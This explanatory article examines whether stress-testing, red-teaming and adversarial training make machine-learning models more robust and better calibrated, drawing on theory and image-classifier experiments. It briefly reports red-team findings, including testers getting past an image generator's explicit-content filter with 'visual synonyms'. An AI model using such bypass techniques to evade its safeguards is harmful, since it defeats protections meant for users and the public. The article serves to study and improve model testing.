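# Does Stress-Testing a Machine-Learning Model Before Release Make It More Robust and Better Calibrated?

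## What stress-testing is, and how it could change a model

A machine-learning model is a program that learns a rule from examples. Developers usually judge it by holding back some of the examples from training, running the model on them and counting the errors. The error count measures how well the model works on similar data, but it reveals little about how the model will handle the fog, unfamiliar accents or hostile users it will encounter after release. To find such weaknesses beforehand, developers or outsiders they recruit stress-test the model by searching for inputs or situations that make it fail.

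Many developers expect stress-testing to reveal a model's failures and also to make the model more robust, meaning it handles unfamiliar inputs better, and better calibrated, meaning it attaches more accurate probabilities to its answers. Whether the model improves in these ways depends a good deal on what happens between the test and the release.

### Red-teaming, simulation and adversarial probing

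In red-teaming, people or other models play the attacker. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company recruits outside experts for this. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Red-teaming can also be automated, with one model writing the attacks and another grading the replies. For one of its image generators, OpenAI combined the two approaches by having GPT-4, a language model, write a larger set of prompts based on those from human testers.

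In simulation, a tester constructs a scenario and runs the model through it. For a model that forecasts a utility's electricity demand, the scenario might be a heat wave of a given length and severity, or a sensor whose readings drift a little further from the truth each day. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues that the usual alternative, adding random noise to the data or blanking out random values, cannot represent structured failures like these. Some tools generate hard cases automatically. *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models* (2024) describes one, GASTeN, that produces realistic synthetic inputs on which a given classifier has low confidence. This kind of search misses inputs on which the classifier is wrong but highly confident, which are the ones most likely to do damage unnoticed.

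Adversarial probing alters an ordinary input until the model's answer changes. For example, a tester might swap one word in a film review for a synonym, and a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative might change its label, even though a human reader would notice no difference. The altered review is called an adversarial example. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) lists variants that change single characters, swap words or insert distracting sentences. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which change will do the most harm, while an attacker without it has to work from inputs and outputs alone.

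People use the terms "red-teaming" and "stress test" loosely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that people say "red-teaming" when they mean AI testing in general, although it is only one phase of that testing. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues apply "stress test" broadly, to any evaluation that probes a model with specially designed inputs. Their definition includes comparing accuracy across groups of patients, even if nobody is attacking the model.

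### From a test result to a different release

Testing a model does not by itself change its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and does not mention fixing them. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red-teaming in practice, found that a typical workflow has four steps: hypothesise the risks, design the tests, run the attacks, and propose mitigations, which someone then has to carry out.

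Ahmad and colleagues point out that red-teamers may test an early snapshot of a model without safety measures, a snapshot with some of them, or the finished product. They note that findings from an early snapshot may no longer apply to the released version.

So stress-testing can only affect the released model through what the developer does with the results. The developer has four main options, which resemble practices that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) collected from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals.

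**Retraining on the failures.** The developer pairs the inputs that broke the model with the right answers, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. This is called adversarial training when the inputs are adversarial examples. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a recent industrial version, in which the company trained an automated red-teamer to find vulnerabilities so that it could fix them before wider deployment. According to Lohn, the method works by broadening the training data until the attacks no longer lie outside it. Its benefit might therefore be limited, because other kinds of attack may still lie outside the data.

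Some repairs leave the model unchanged. Red-teamers working on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI reinforced the defences before release. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which is the model together with the software around it. A better filter can make the system safer against a known trick while leaving the model as fragile as before.

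**Choosing among candidates.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the parameters' random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues found that models that differed only in such choices, and scored equally well on held-back data, could behave very differently on stress tests. A developer could therefore train several versions, stress-test them all and release the best without repairing any of them. Lohn compares this to drug development, where companies put forward many candidates and most fail certification.

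**Correcting confidence or setting thresholds.** The developer can leave the model's answers unchanged and change how far anyone relies on them. One way is to rescale the model's confidence figures. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's output scores by one fitted number. Another way is to set a confidence level below which the model should not act alone. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a disease-detection network that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low. The correction methods in that paper assume that the data used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as the data the model will meet, and this assumption fails under unfamiliar conditions. A handover also requires someone who can take control, and Lohn observes that a car without a steering wheel cannot hand over to a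 sleeping passenger.

**Restricting or delaying release.** In 2025 the outside testers Apollo Research advised Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it did so because tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The concern was misuse more than wrong answers. Anthropic released a public version with safeguards, Fable 5, less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

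Anthropic states on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards and in who can use them, with Mythos 5.2 limited to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 generally available. A restriction like this can reduce harmful failures in the world without making the model more robust, because it changes which inputs and which people reach the model.

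Only retraining changes what a given model has learned. Choosing among candidate models can still give users a more robust one, and correcting a model's confidence scores can improve calibration without making more of its answers correct. Someone who reports that "testing improved the model" might mean any of these.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training set are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution. Shifts can arise in several ways.

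*Corrupted inputs* are degraded versions of familiar material, such as a blurred photograph, a noisy phone call, or a message full of typing errors. *New sources* supply clean material from somewhere else, such as another hospital's scanner or speakers from another region. *BREEDS* (2020) studies a variant in which the categories stay the same but their members change, as when a classifier that learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels is tested on greyhounds. *New tasks* require a different kind of work, such as writing code when the model was trained to answer factual questions. *New attacks* come from an opponent who has changed methods.

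Lohn reproduces word error rates for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system from the mid-2010s, next to those of human transcribers. On one set of clearly read newspaper sentences, the system got 3.1% of words wrong and the humans 5.0%. On real recordings with background noise, the figures were 21.6% and 11.8%. On Indian-accented English, they were 22.9% and 22.2%. The system lost its lead under both shifts, but it did far worse than the humans on noisy recordings and about as well as them on accented speech, a difference that a single number for robustness would have hidden.

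Robustness to one shift need not bring robustness to another, partly for a geometric reason. Adversarial training for images typically guards against a defined set of changes, such as all those that alter each pixel's brightness by no more than a small amount. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the subject, explains that if the attack finds the worst change in the set, the model's accuracy under attack is a lower bound on its accuracy under any change in the set. This bound does not apply to changes outside the set. Thick fog, for example, alters pixels by far more than the permitted amount, and so does photographing a chair from above instead of from the front.

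Opponents add a further difficulty because they adapt. Lohn notes that defences against adversarial examples often fail once the attacker changes behaviour, whereas snow "will not change the way it falls" to interfere with a model. By that argument, weather should be an easier problem, but it is still a different one, and training for one condition can worsen performance in another. Kumar and Mishra give the example of alignment techniques that aim to make a language model fairer but may weaken its performance on out-of-distribution data.

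The broadest early measurement of whether robustness to one kind of shift carries over to another comes from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran 204 image classifiers, all built for the standard photograph collection ImageNet, through 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, using existing images modified with noise, simulated fog or adversarial changes. Others were natural, using unmodified photographs from a new source, such as ImageNetV2, which reproduces ImageNet's test set with newly collected photographs. Models that held up unusually well on the synthetic tests mostly did not do so on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

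These are averages over many corruptions and attacks, and Taori and colleagues found that some individual ones, including brightness changes and blur, predicted natural robustness better than the rest. The models are also image classifiers from 2020 or earlier. Transfer is still possible, but the result means that a good score against simulated fog or pixel attacks is weak evidence about performance on photographs from a new source, so anyone who claims transfer has to measure it.

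### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts a model's *n* predictions into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Within each bin one compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

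$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The best possible score is zero.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at 95% confidence and 40 at 70%. Then conditions shift, and its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same.

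| Predictions | Stated confidence | Accuracy before the shift | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| 40 | 70% | 60% | 45% |

Before the shift, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. After the shift, they are 0.20 and 0.25, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22.

Suppose a hospital sets a confidence threshold of 90%, so the model decides the 60 cases that meet it and a doctor sees the other 40. The model got 6 of its 60 decisions wrong before the shift and gets 15 wrong after it, but its confidence figures haven't changed, so the hospital can't detect the extra errors from them.

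Accuracy and calibration don't always change together, so a study that reports only accuracy can't show whether stress-testing improves calibration. If confidence in the example had dropped along with accuracy, to 75% and 45%, the ECE after the shift would have been zero, even though the model now got 37 answers in 100 wrong instead of 22. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that a much deeper modern image network was more accurate than a small older one but worse calibrated, with confidence well above its accuracy.

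*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticizes the ECE because the user has to choose the bins, and the choice can matter a lot. If the 40 less confident predictions in the example before the shift were right 80% of the time instead of 60%, the ECE with two bins would still be 0.07. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the overconfidence in one group would nearly cancel the underconfidence in the other. Average confidence would be 85% and accuracy 86%, so the ECE would fall to 0.01.

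An average can also hide a large error in one bin. For uses where that would be dangerous, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points to the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which rises from 0.10 to 0.25 in the original example. A low ECE also does not make confidence useful. A model that is right 78% of the time and reports 78% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

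### What an ideal experiment would look like

Ideally, a test of whether stress-testing improves the released model would compare two otherwise identical groups of models, with the same architecture, number of training examples and amount of computation. Developers would use part of these resources to find failures and retrain on them in one group, and to train on additional ordinary data in the other.

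The equal budget matters because a stress-tested model that received extra examples might do better for that reason alone. Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped with natural shifts, though even that did not always work.

Each group would need several models, randomly assigned. D'Amour and colleagues showed how much two models can differ when only the random seed changes, so any difference between one stress-tested model and one control could easily be due to chance. The experiment would also test one route at a time. If the developers both retrained the stress-tested models and corrected their confidence, nobody could tell which step had helped.

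The experimenters would then test both groups on ordinary data, the attacks that the developers had trained on, and shifts that nobody had trained for. These shifts would be a new corruption, a new data source, a new task, and a held-out attack, meaning a kind of attack reserved for testing. Ideally, someone outside the project would choose them after training had finished. The experimenters would record accuracy and calibration on every set, using the same bins throughout and fitting any confidence correction on the same data for both groups.

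Reading the accuracy figures takes some care. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under a shift, next to another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better under the shift, but it lost 14 points on the way there and the first lost only 5. They propose a measure they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

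Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is model *f*'s accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy under the shift, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A positive ρ means the model does better under the shift than expected from its standard accuracy. A method could raise ρ and still lower accuracy on both tests, so the difference in shifted accuracy between the two groups has to be reported alongside ρ.

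The full experiment would be very expensive for the largest language models, because a developer would have to pay for all of training more than once. A cheaper version would start both groups from the same partly trained model and train them differently only in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This would miss any effect of stress-testing on the earlier stage, but the comparison would still be fair. Studies with less strict designs can still be informative if readers consider what else could have produced the result, such as extra data, a lucky random seed, or a test attack very similar to the ones used in training.

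## What theory predicts about untested conditions

Adversarial training is the easiest repair to analyse, because its goal fits in one formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

In the formula, *x* is an input, such as a photograph, *y* is its right answer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss *L* rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The attacker may add a change δ to the input, chosen from the set *S* of allowed changes, which for images usually means a limit of ε per pixel. The "max" is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. The expectation 𝔼 is the average of that worst-case loss over examples from *D*, the distribution behind the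 training data, and the "min" means adjusting the parameters to make that average as small as possible.

In practice, the developer attacks the current model, updates it on the attacked inputs, and repeats. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes small steps in whichever direction raises the loss and returns to *S* whenever a step leaves it.

If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no allowed attack can fool the model. But projected gradient descent only searches for the worst change and might miss it. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and never found a change much worse than the rest, though they say isolated ones could exist. On harder problems, training also leaves the loss far from small. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, classified 46% of images correctly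 under their strongest attacks.

The formula takes the maximum over changes in *S* and the average over inputs from *D*, so it does not cover changes outside *S* or kinds of input missing from *D*.

### How far the guarantee stretches

The guarantee does cover some shifts in the data as a whole. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far the inputs of one would have to move to turn it into the other. If every input moves by less than ε, the distribution also moves by less than ε. *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* (2021) uses this to prove that a model robust to small input changes also has limited error on every distribution close enough to the training one. The proof does not apply to distributions farther away. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), a theoretical study of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, likewise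 defines robustness over distributions within a fixed distance of an assumed one.

Many shifts that worry developers fall outside any such ball. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), the distribution can move arbitrarily far when a misleading correlation changes between training and use. For example, a photograph of a cow on a beach differs in most of its pixels from training photographs of cows in meadows. A developer could train against a much larger set of changes, but too large a set may make the model worse on ordinary data (*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2025).

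### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better training method would not remove the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner that gets labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from the target distribution, where it will be used. They proved that such a learner can fail even if the inputs from the two distributions look almost alike and each input has the same right answer in both.

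Their construction uses points packed closely along a line. The source data contain only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target data contain only the even-numbered points, whose labels the learner never sees. In one world the even points are all labelled 0, and in another they are all labelled 1. The learner's data are identical in both worlds, and whatever rule it picks, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. So for any learning algorithm, however much data of this kind it gets, there is a world in which, at least half the time, it gets at least half the target cases wrong.

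Such cases are rare in real data, because similar inputs usually have similar answers, and the paper acknowledges that learning across distributions often works in practice. But expecting similar inputs to have similar answers under new conditions is an assumption that nobody can check from the old data alone.

A companion paper spells out what would be enough. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for classifiers with two possible answers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

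$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\mathcal{D}_S,\mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda$$

A classifier's error on a new (target) distribution is at most its error on the training (source) distribution, plus half of *d*, a measure of how much the inputs differ between the two, plus λ, the lowest combined error that any single available classifier achieves on both. We can estimate *d* from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires labels from the target.

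The impossibility theorem shows that neither a small *d* nor a small λ is enough without the other. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

Stress-testing can help here, because a tester who tries the model in a new condition and records the right answers supplies the labels that the theorem's learner lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning in tested conditions. Under the theorem, transfer to untested conditions may still succeed, but confidence that it will has to rest on some assumption about how the conditions are related.

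### Fragile features and misleading features

One argument for transfer is that adversarial training forces a model to drop fragile features, which are patterns that predict the answer but can be reversed by a tiny change. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tested this in toy models, using artificial data in which the researchers chose the fragile features in advance. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly those features at every feature frequency tested. At two of those frequencies, an ordinary model had room for every feature and dropped none, but the adversarially trained model still dropped the fragile ones. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cites studies suggesting that the remaining features are closer to what people use to recognise things. If so, they might also hold up better in new conditions.

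Another argument is that worst-case training acts as regularisation, a general name for methods that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, made this exact for linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the input's features. For normally distributed data, the adversarial loss equals:

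$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \bigl(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\bigr)^2$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary expected squared error, ε is the attacker's budget, and $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ measures the size of the weights. The constants are $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$. With no attacker (ε = 0), the formula reduces to the ordinary error. The derivation relies on the fact that, for every input, the attacker's best move adds exactly $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ to the size of the error. Training against this attacker therefore penalizes large weights. Smaller weights limit how much any change to the input can move the prediction, including changes larger than ε, so some of the benefit should extend beyond the attacks used in training and fade gradually.

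The same penalty can also do harm by favouring a spurious feature, which merely correlates with the answer in the training data, over a core feature, which determines the answer. In a photograph of a bird, the core feature might be the bird and the spurious one the background. Whether the penalty favours the spurious feature depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. An ℓ₁ budget limits the total size of the changes to all features, an ℓ₂ budget limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, and an ℓ∞ budget limits each feature's change separately.

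The table gives $\lVert\theta\rVert_q$ for three models that make identical predictions on training data in which the two features always agree. In the last column, the spurious feature's values are three times as large, so a third of the weight on that feature has the same effect on the prediction.

| Attack budget | Core feature only | Even split, equal scales | Spurious feature only, triple scale |
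|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ℓ₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ attacks, relying partly on the spurious feature lowers the model's penalty, because the attacker must then divide a fixed budget among more features. Under ℓ∞ attacks, spreading the weight doesn't lower the penalty, and the model benefits from using the spurious feature only when that feature has a larger scale than the core feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features that were only partly correlated. When they then broke the correlation, performance always dropped more for a model trained on all five features than for one restricted to the core features.

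A feature can be spurious without being fragile, though the case for transfer tends to conflate the two properties. A meadow in the background is poor evidence that an animal is a cow, but an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly can't turn the grass into sand. Training that penalizes reliance on fragile features may therefore push a model towards relying on the background.

Moayeri and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10 by tinting half the categories slightly red and the other half slightly green, with some exceptions. The more reliable the tint, the better an ordinarily trained network did under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. They also found that adversarially trained image networks usually relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially after ℓ₂ training.

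Their theorem covers only a linear model with unlimited data, in which core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. It would not cover a colour that belongs to the object itself. It also does not explain why ℓ∞ training seemed to *reduce* reliance on backgrounds in some of their networks.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, suggest when that could happen. They studied a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. They varied how often the spurious feature agreed with the right answer and how separable each feature was, meaning how far apart the two classes lay relative to the noise. To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to generate attacks, and trained a second on the attacked data. They then compared the two on balanced data in which the spurious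 feature was useless.

Both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks could make the second classifier worse when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core one. When the correlation was moderate, small ℓ∞ attacks improved the classifier over a wide range of separability. They still improved it under a strong correlation if the core feature was easier to separate. Attacking at every training step, as in normal adversarial training, gave matching results, but only on synthetic data.

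These results are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues, who also found that ℓ∞ training is harmful only under some conditions. Theory therefore gives no general prediction of whether adversarial training helps or hurts under a new background or in a new hospital, because the effect depends on the type of attack, the strength of the misleading correlation and the relative separability of the features. Wang and colleagues admit that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer can't easily tell which case applies.

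### Why confidence should fall

Theory is clearer about confidence. It predicts that adversarial training will make a classifier underconfident on ordinary inputs. A classifier's usual training loss is lowest when the classifier is calibrated on its training examples. In adversarial training, those examples have been altered to cause errors, so they are harder to classify. The classifier learns a lower level of confidence to suit them and carries it over to ordinary inputs.

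As a simple example, suppose half the patients are sick and a test measures one number *x*, which averages +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a patient is sick are 2*x*, so a patient with *x* = 1 has an 88% chance of being sick. A model trained in the ordinary way on enough data would learn this relationship.

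If an attacker can shift each measurement by up to 0.5, the attacker lowers the sick patients' measurements and raises the healthy patients', so the averages in training become +0.5 and −0.5. The best log-odds for those data are *x*, and the adversarially trained model gives the same patient a 73% probability of being sick. Both models classify every patient with a positive measurement as sick, so they make the same decisions and have the same accuracy. Adversarial training here has exactly the same effect as temperature scaling with a temperature of 2.

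Whether that is an improvement depends on the conditions in which the hospital uses the test:

| Averages in use | True probability at *x* = 1 | Ordinary model reports | Adversarially trained model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (no shift) | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| ±0.5 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| ±0.25 | 62% | 88% | 73% |

Without a shift, the ordinary model is perfectly calibrated and the adversarially trained model is underconfident by 15 points. When the signal weakens by exactly the amount the attacker used, the adversarially trained model is perfectly calibrated and the ordinary model is overconfident. When the signal weakens further, both are overconfident, the ordinary model by 26 points and the adversarially trained model by 11. Adversarial training lowers confidence, so it improves calibration only where the ordinary model would be overconfident.

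Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, also conclude that adversarial training yields probabilities less confident than the true ones. They consider this a benefit because it leaves an attacker less room to push the model's uncertainty up or down. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) criticizes adversarial training for correcting mainly overconfident mistakes and neglecting underconfidence. Its example is an altered image that a well-trained network still classified correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence.

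The simple case also assumes unlimited data. A large network can memorise its attacked training examples and become overconfident on new attacks. This may have happened in *Soften to Defend* (2024), where adversarial training gave better calibration than ordinary training on clean images, but calibration error on attacked images rose rapidly during training. Adversarial training could therefore improve or worsen calibration in real networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports a tendency towards worse calibration, whereas earlier work on one family of networks had found an improvement.

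A developer could instead lower a model's confidence only on inputs where that confidence is likely to be wrong. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found that predictions are more likely to be badly calibrated on inputs that are easy to attack. They trained a model with less certain labels on those inputs, and its calibration improved, even under distribution shift.

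### What a clean test record proves

Developers often conclude that a model must be reliable because it has passed thousands of tests. If a model passes 3,000 tests in a row, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, assuming it fails each test independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of passing all 3,000 is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is less than 0.05 when *p* is above about 0.001. For other numbers of tests, the 95% limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

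The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble actual use. If the 3,000 tests are 30 prompts with 100 rewordings each, and all versions of a prompt pass or fail together, they count as 30 tests and the bound rises to almost 10%. If the developer finds failures and retrains the model, they have to restart the count with fresh tests of the new model. Red-teamers' attacks do not resemble ordinary use, so if they all fail, the result bounds only the success rate of similar attacks.

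The bound also doesn't apply to conditions that the tests left out. Suppose 98% of use falls in tested conditions, where the model fails at the bound's rate of 0.1%, and 2% falls in untested conditions, where it fails 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.30 ≈ 0.007, or 7 in 1,000, and six of those seven failures come from the untested conditions.

Passing another 27,000 tests of the same kind would lower the total only to about 6 in 1,000. Ten tests in the neglected conditions would have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure, but someone would first have to think of those conditions.

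## Image classifiers: accuracy after adversarial training

Researchers can't tell from theory whether adversarial training helps a model in new conditions, so they have had to measure it. They did most of this work between 2019 and 2023, on image classifiers that are small by today's standards. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of networks with the same architecture and training photographs, only one of which was adversarially trained. Larger surveys compare hundreds of published models and cover more conditions, but those models also differ in size, training data and many other respects.

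### The size of the attack

For *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021), Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained copies of ResNet-18, a small standard network, on CIFAR-10. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 simulated corruptions (types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage) to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities. A network trained normally classified 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. A network trained on attacks that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, reached 82.7%. With a limit of 8/255, the standard size in this field, accuracy fell to 73.8%, slightly below the normally trained network's.

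Training on large attacks makes a network less accurate on clean images, and its accuracy on corrupted images then falls too. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with corruptions. Kireev and colleagues note that these studies used publicly available robust models without adjusting the attack size. One of them, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), found that adversarial training could sharply reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to ImageNet photographs.

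The best result in this comparison, 83.4%, came from training on ℓ₂ attacks with a budget of 0.1. The corrupted images were about ten times that ℓ₂ distance from the originals, so the improvement extended well beyond the changes used in training. This fits the regularisation argument from linear regression, in which smaller weights limit the effect of input changes of any size.

The gain almost disappeared on larger photographs. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% after training with ℓ∞ attacks and to 48.4% with ℓ₂ attacks. Gains this small might be due to a lucky random seed. The researchers also chose the attack size by checking accuracy on the test corruptions. They report that choosing it on separate corruptions gave the same results, but a developer would still need some corrupted images to make that choice.

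### Keeping clean and attacked images apart

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, got larger gains on full-size photographs. They started from the familiar drop in accuracy on ordinary images. EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, classified 81.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly after normal training, but only 78.2% after training on attacked images alone. They suspected that the drop came from the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it according to their average and spread. Clean and attacked images produce signals with different averages and spreads, so a single set of layers suits neither.

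AdvProp trains the network on a clean and an attacked version of every image. Each version has its own normalisation layers, but both share the rest of the network. After training, the developer removes the normalisation layers for attacked images.

The researchers compared eight sizes of EfficientNet with and without AdvProp on three difficult test sets. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs chosen because classifiers often mislabel them. Stylized-ImageNet removes the texture from images but keeps their overall shapes. For ImageNet-C, the table gives errors relative to AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100, and lower scores are better.

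| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 (smallest) | 70.7 → 66.2 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 13.1% → 14.6% |
| B3 | 62.9 → 57.8 | 17.9% → 18.0% | 17.8% → 21.4% |
| B5 | 62.3 → 56.2 | 29.4% → 34.4% | 20.8% → 24.4% |
| B7 (largest) | 59.4 → 52.9 | 37.7% → 44.7% | 21.8% → 26.6% |

AdvProp improved all 24 results, including those for the four network sizes left out of the table, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. ImageNet-A matters most here because its difficulties are not simulated. On that set, the small networks gained almost nothing, while the largest gained seven points.

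Some of the benefit came from the adversarial examples themselves. When Xie and colleagues trained B7 on the same mixture with ordinary normalisation layers, it scored 56.0 on ImageNet-C, 40.4% on ImageNet-A and 25.1% on Stylized-ImageNet, still better than normal training on all three. In ResNets, training on the mixture with ordinary layers lowered accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs by 1.4 to 3.2 points, whereas AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the AdvProp comparison on a ResNet-50 and reported gains of 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 6.0 on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories.

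AdvProp's separate batch-normalization layers may matter less than the size of the attack, at least on small images. Kireev and colleagues measured 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with AdvProp and 82.7% with plain adversarial training at a well-chosen attack size.

The networks in each pair had the same architecture and photographs but used different amounts of computation. The strongest attack in the main AdvProp experiments takes five steps, and the network then learns from two versions of each image. This requires roughly seven passes through the network, compared with one in normal training. The comparison falls short of the ideal experiment because it didn't include ordinary networks that used the same amount of computation in some other way.

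### Better in noise, worse in fog

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large differences between them. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment by Ford and others on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with every type of noise and many types of blur, but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

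Yin and colleagues explain the split by spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect broad patterns. Attacks on an ordinary network also work mainly by changing fine detail, so adversarial training makes the network rely less on detail and more on broad patterns. This leaves it vulnerable when fog weakens those patterns.

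To test this, the researchers added noise of equal strength in different frequency bands. In the lowest band, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. In the high bands, the adversarially trained network made far fewer errors.

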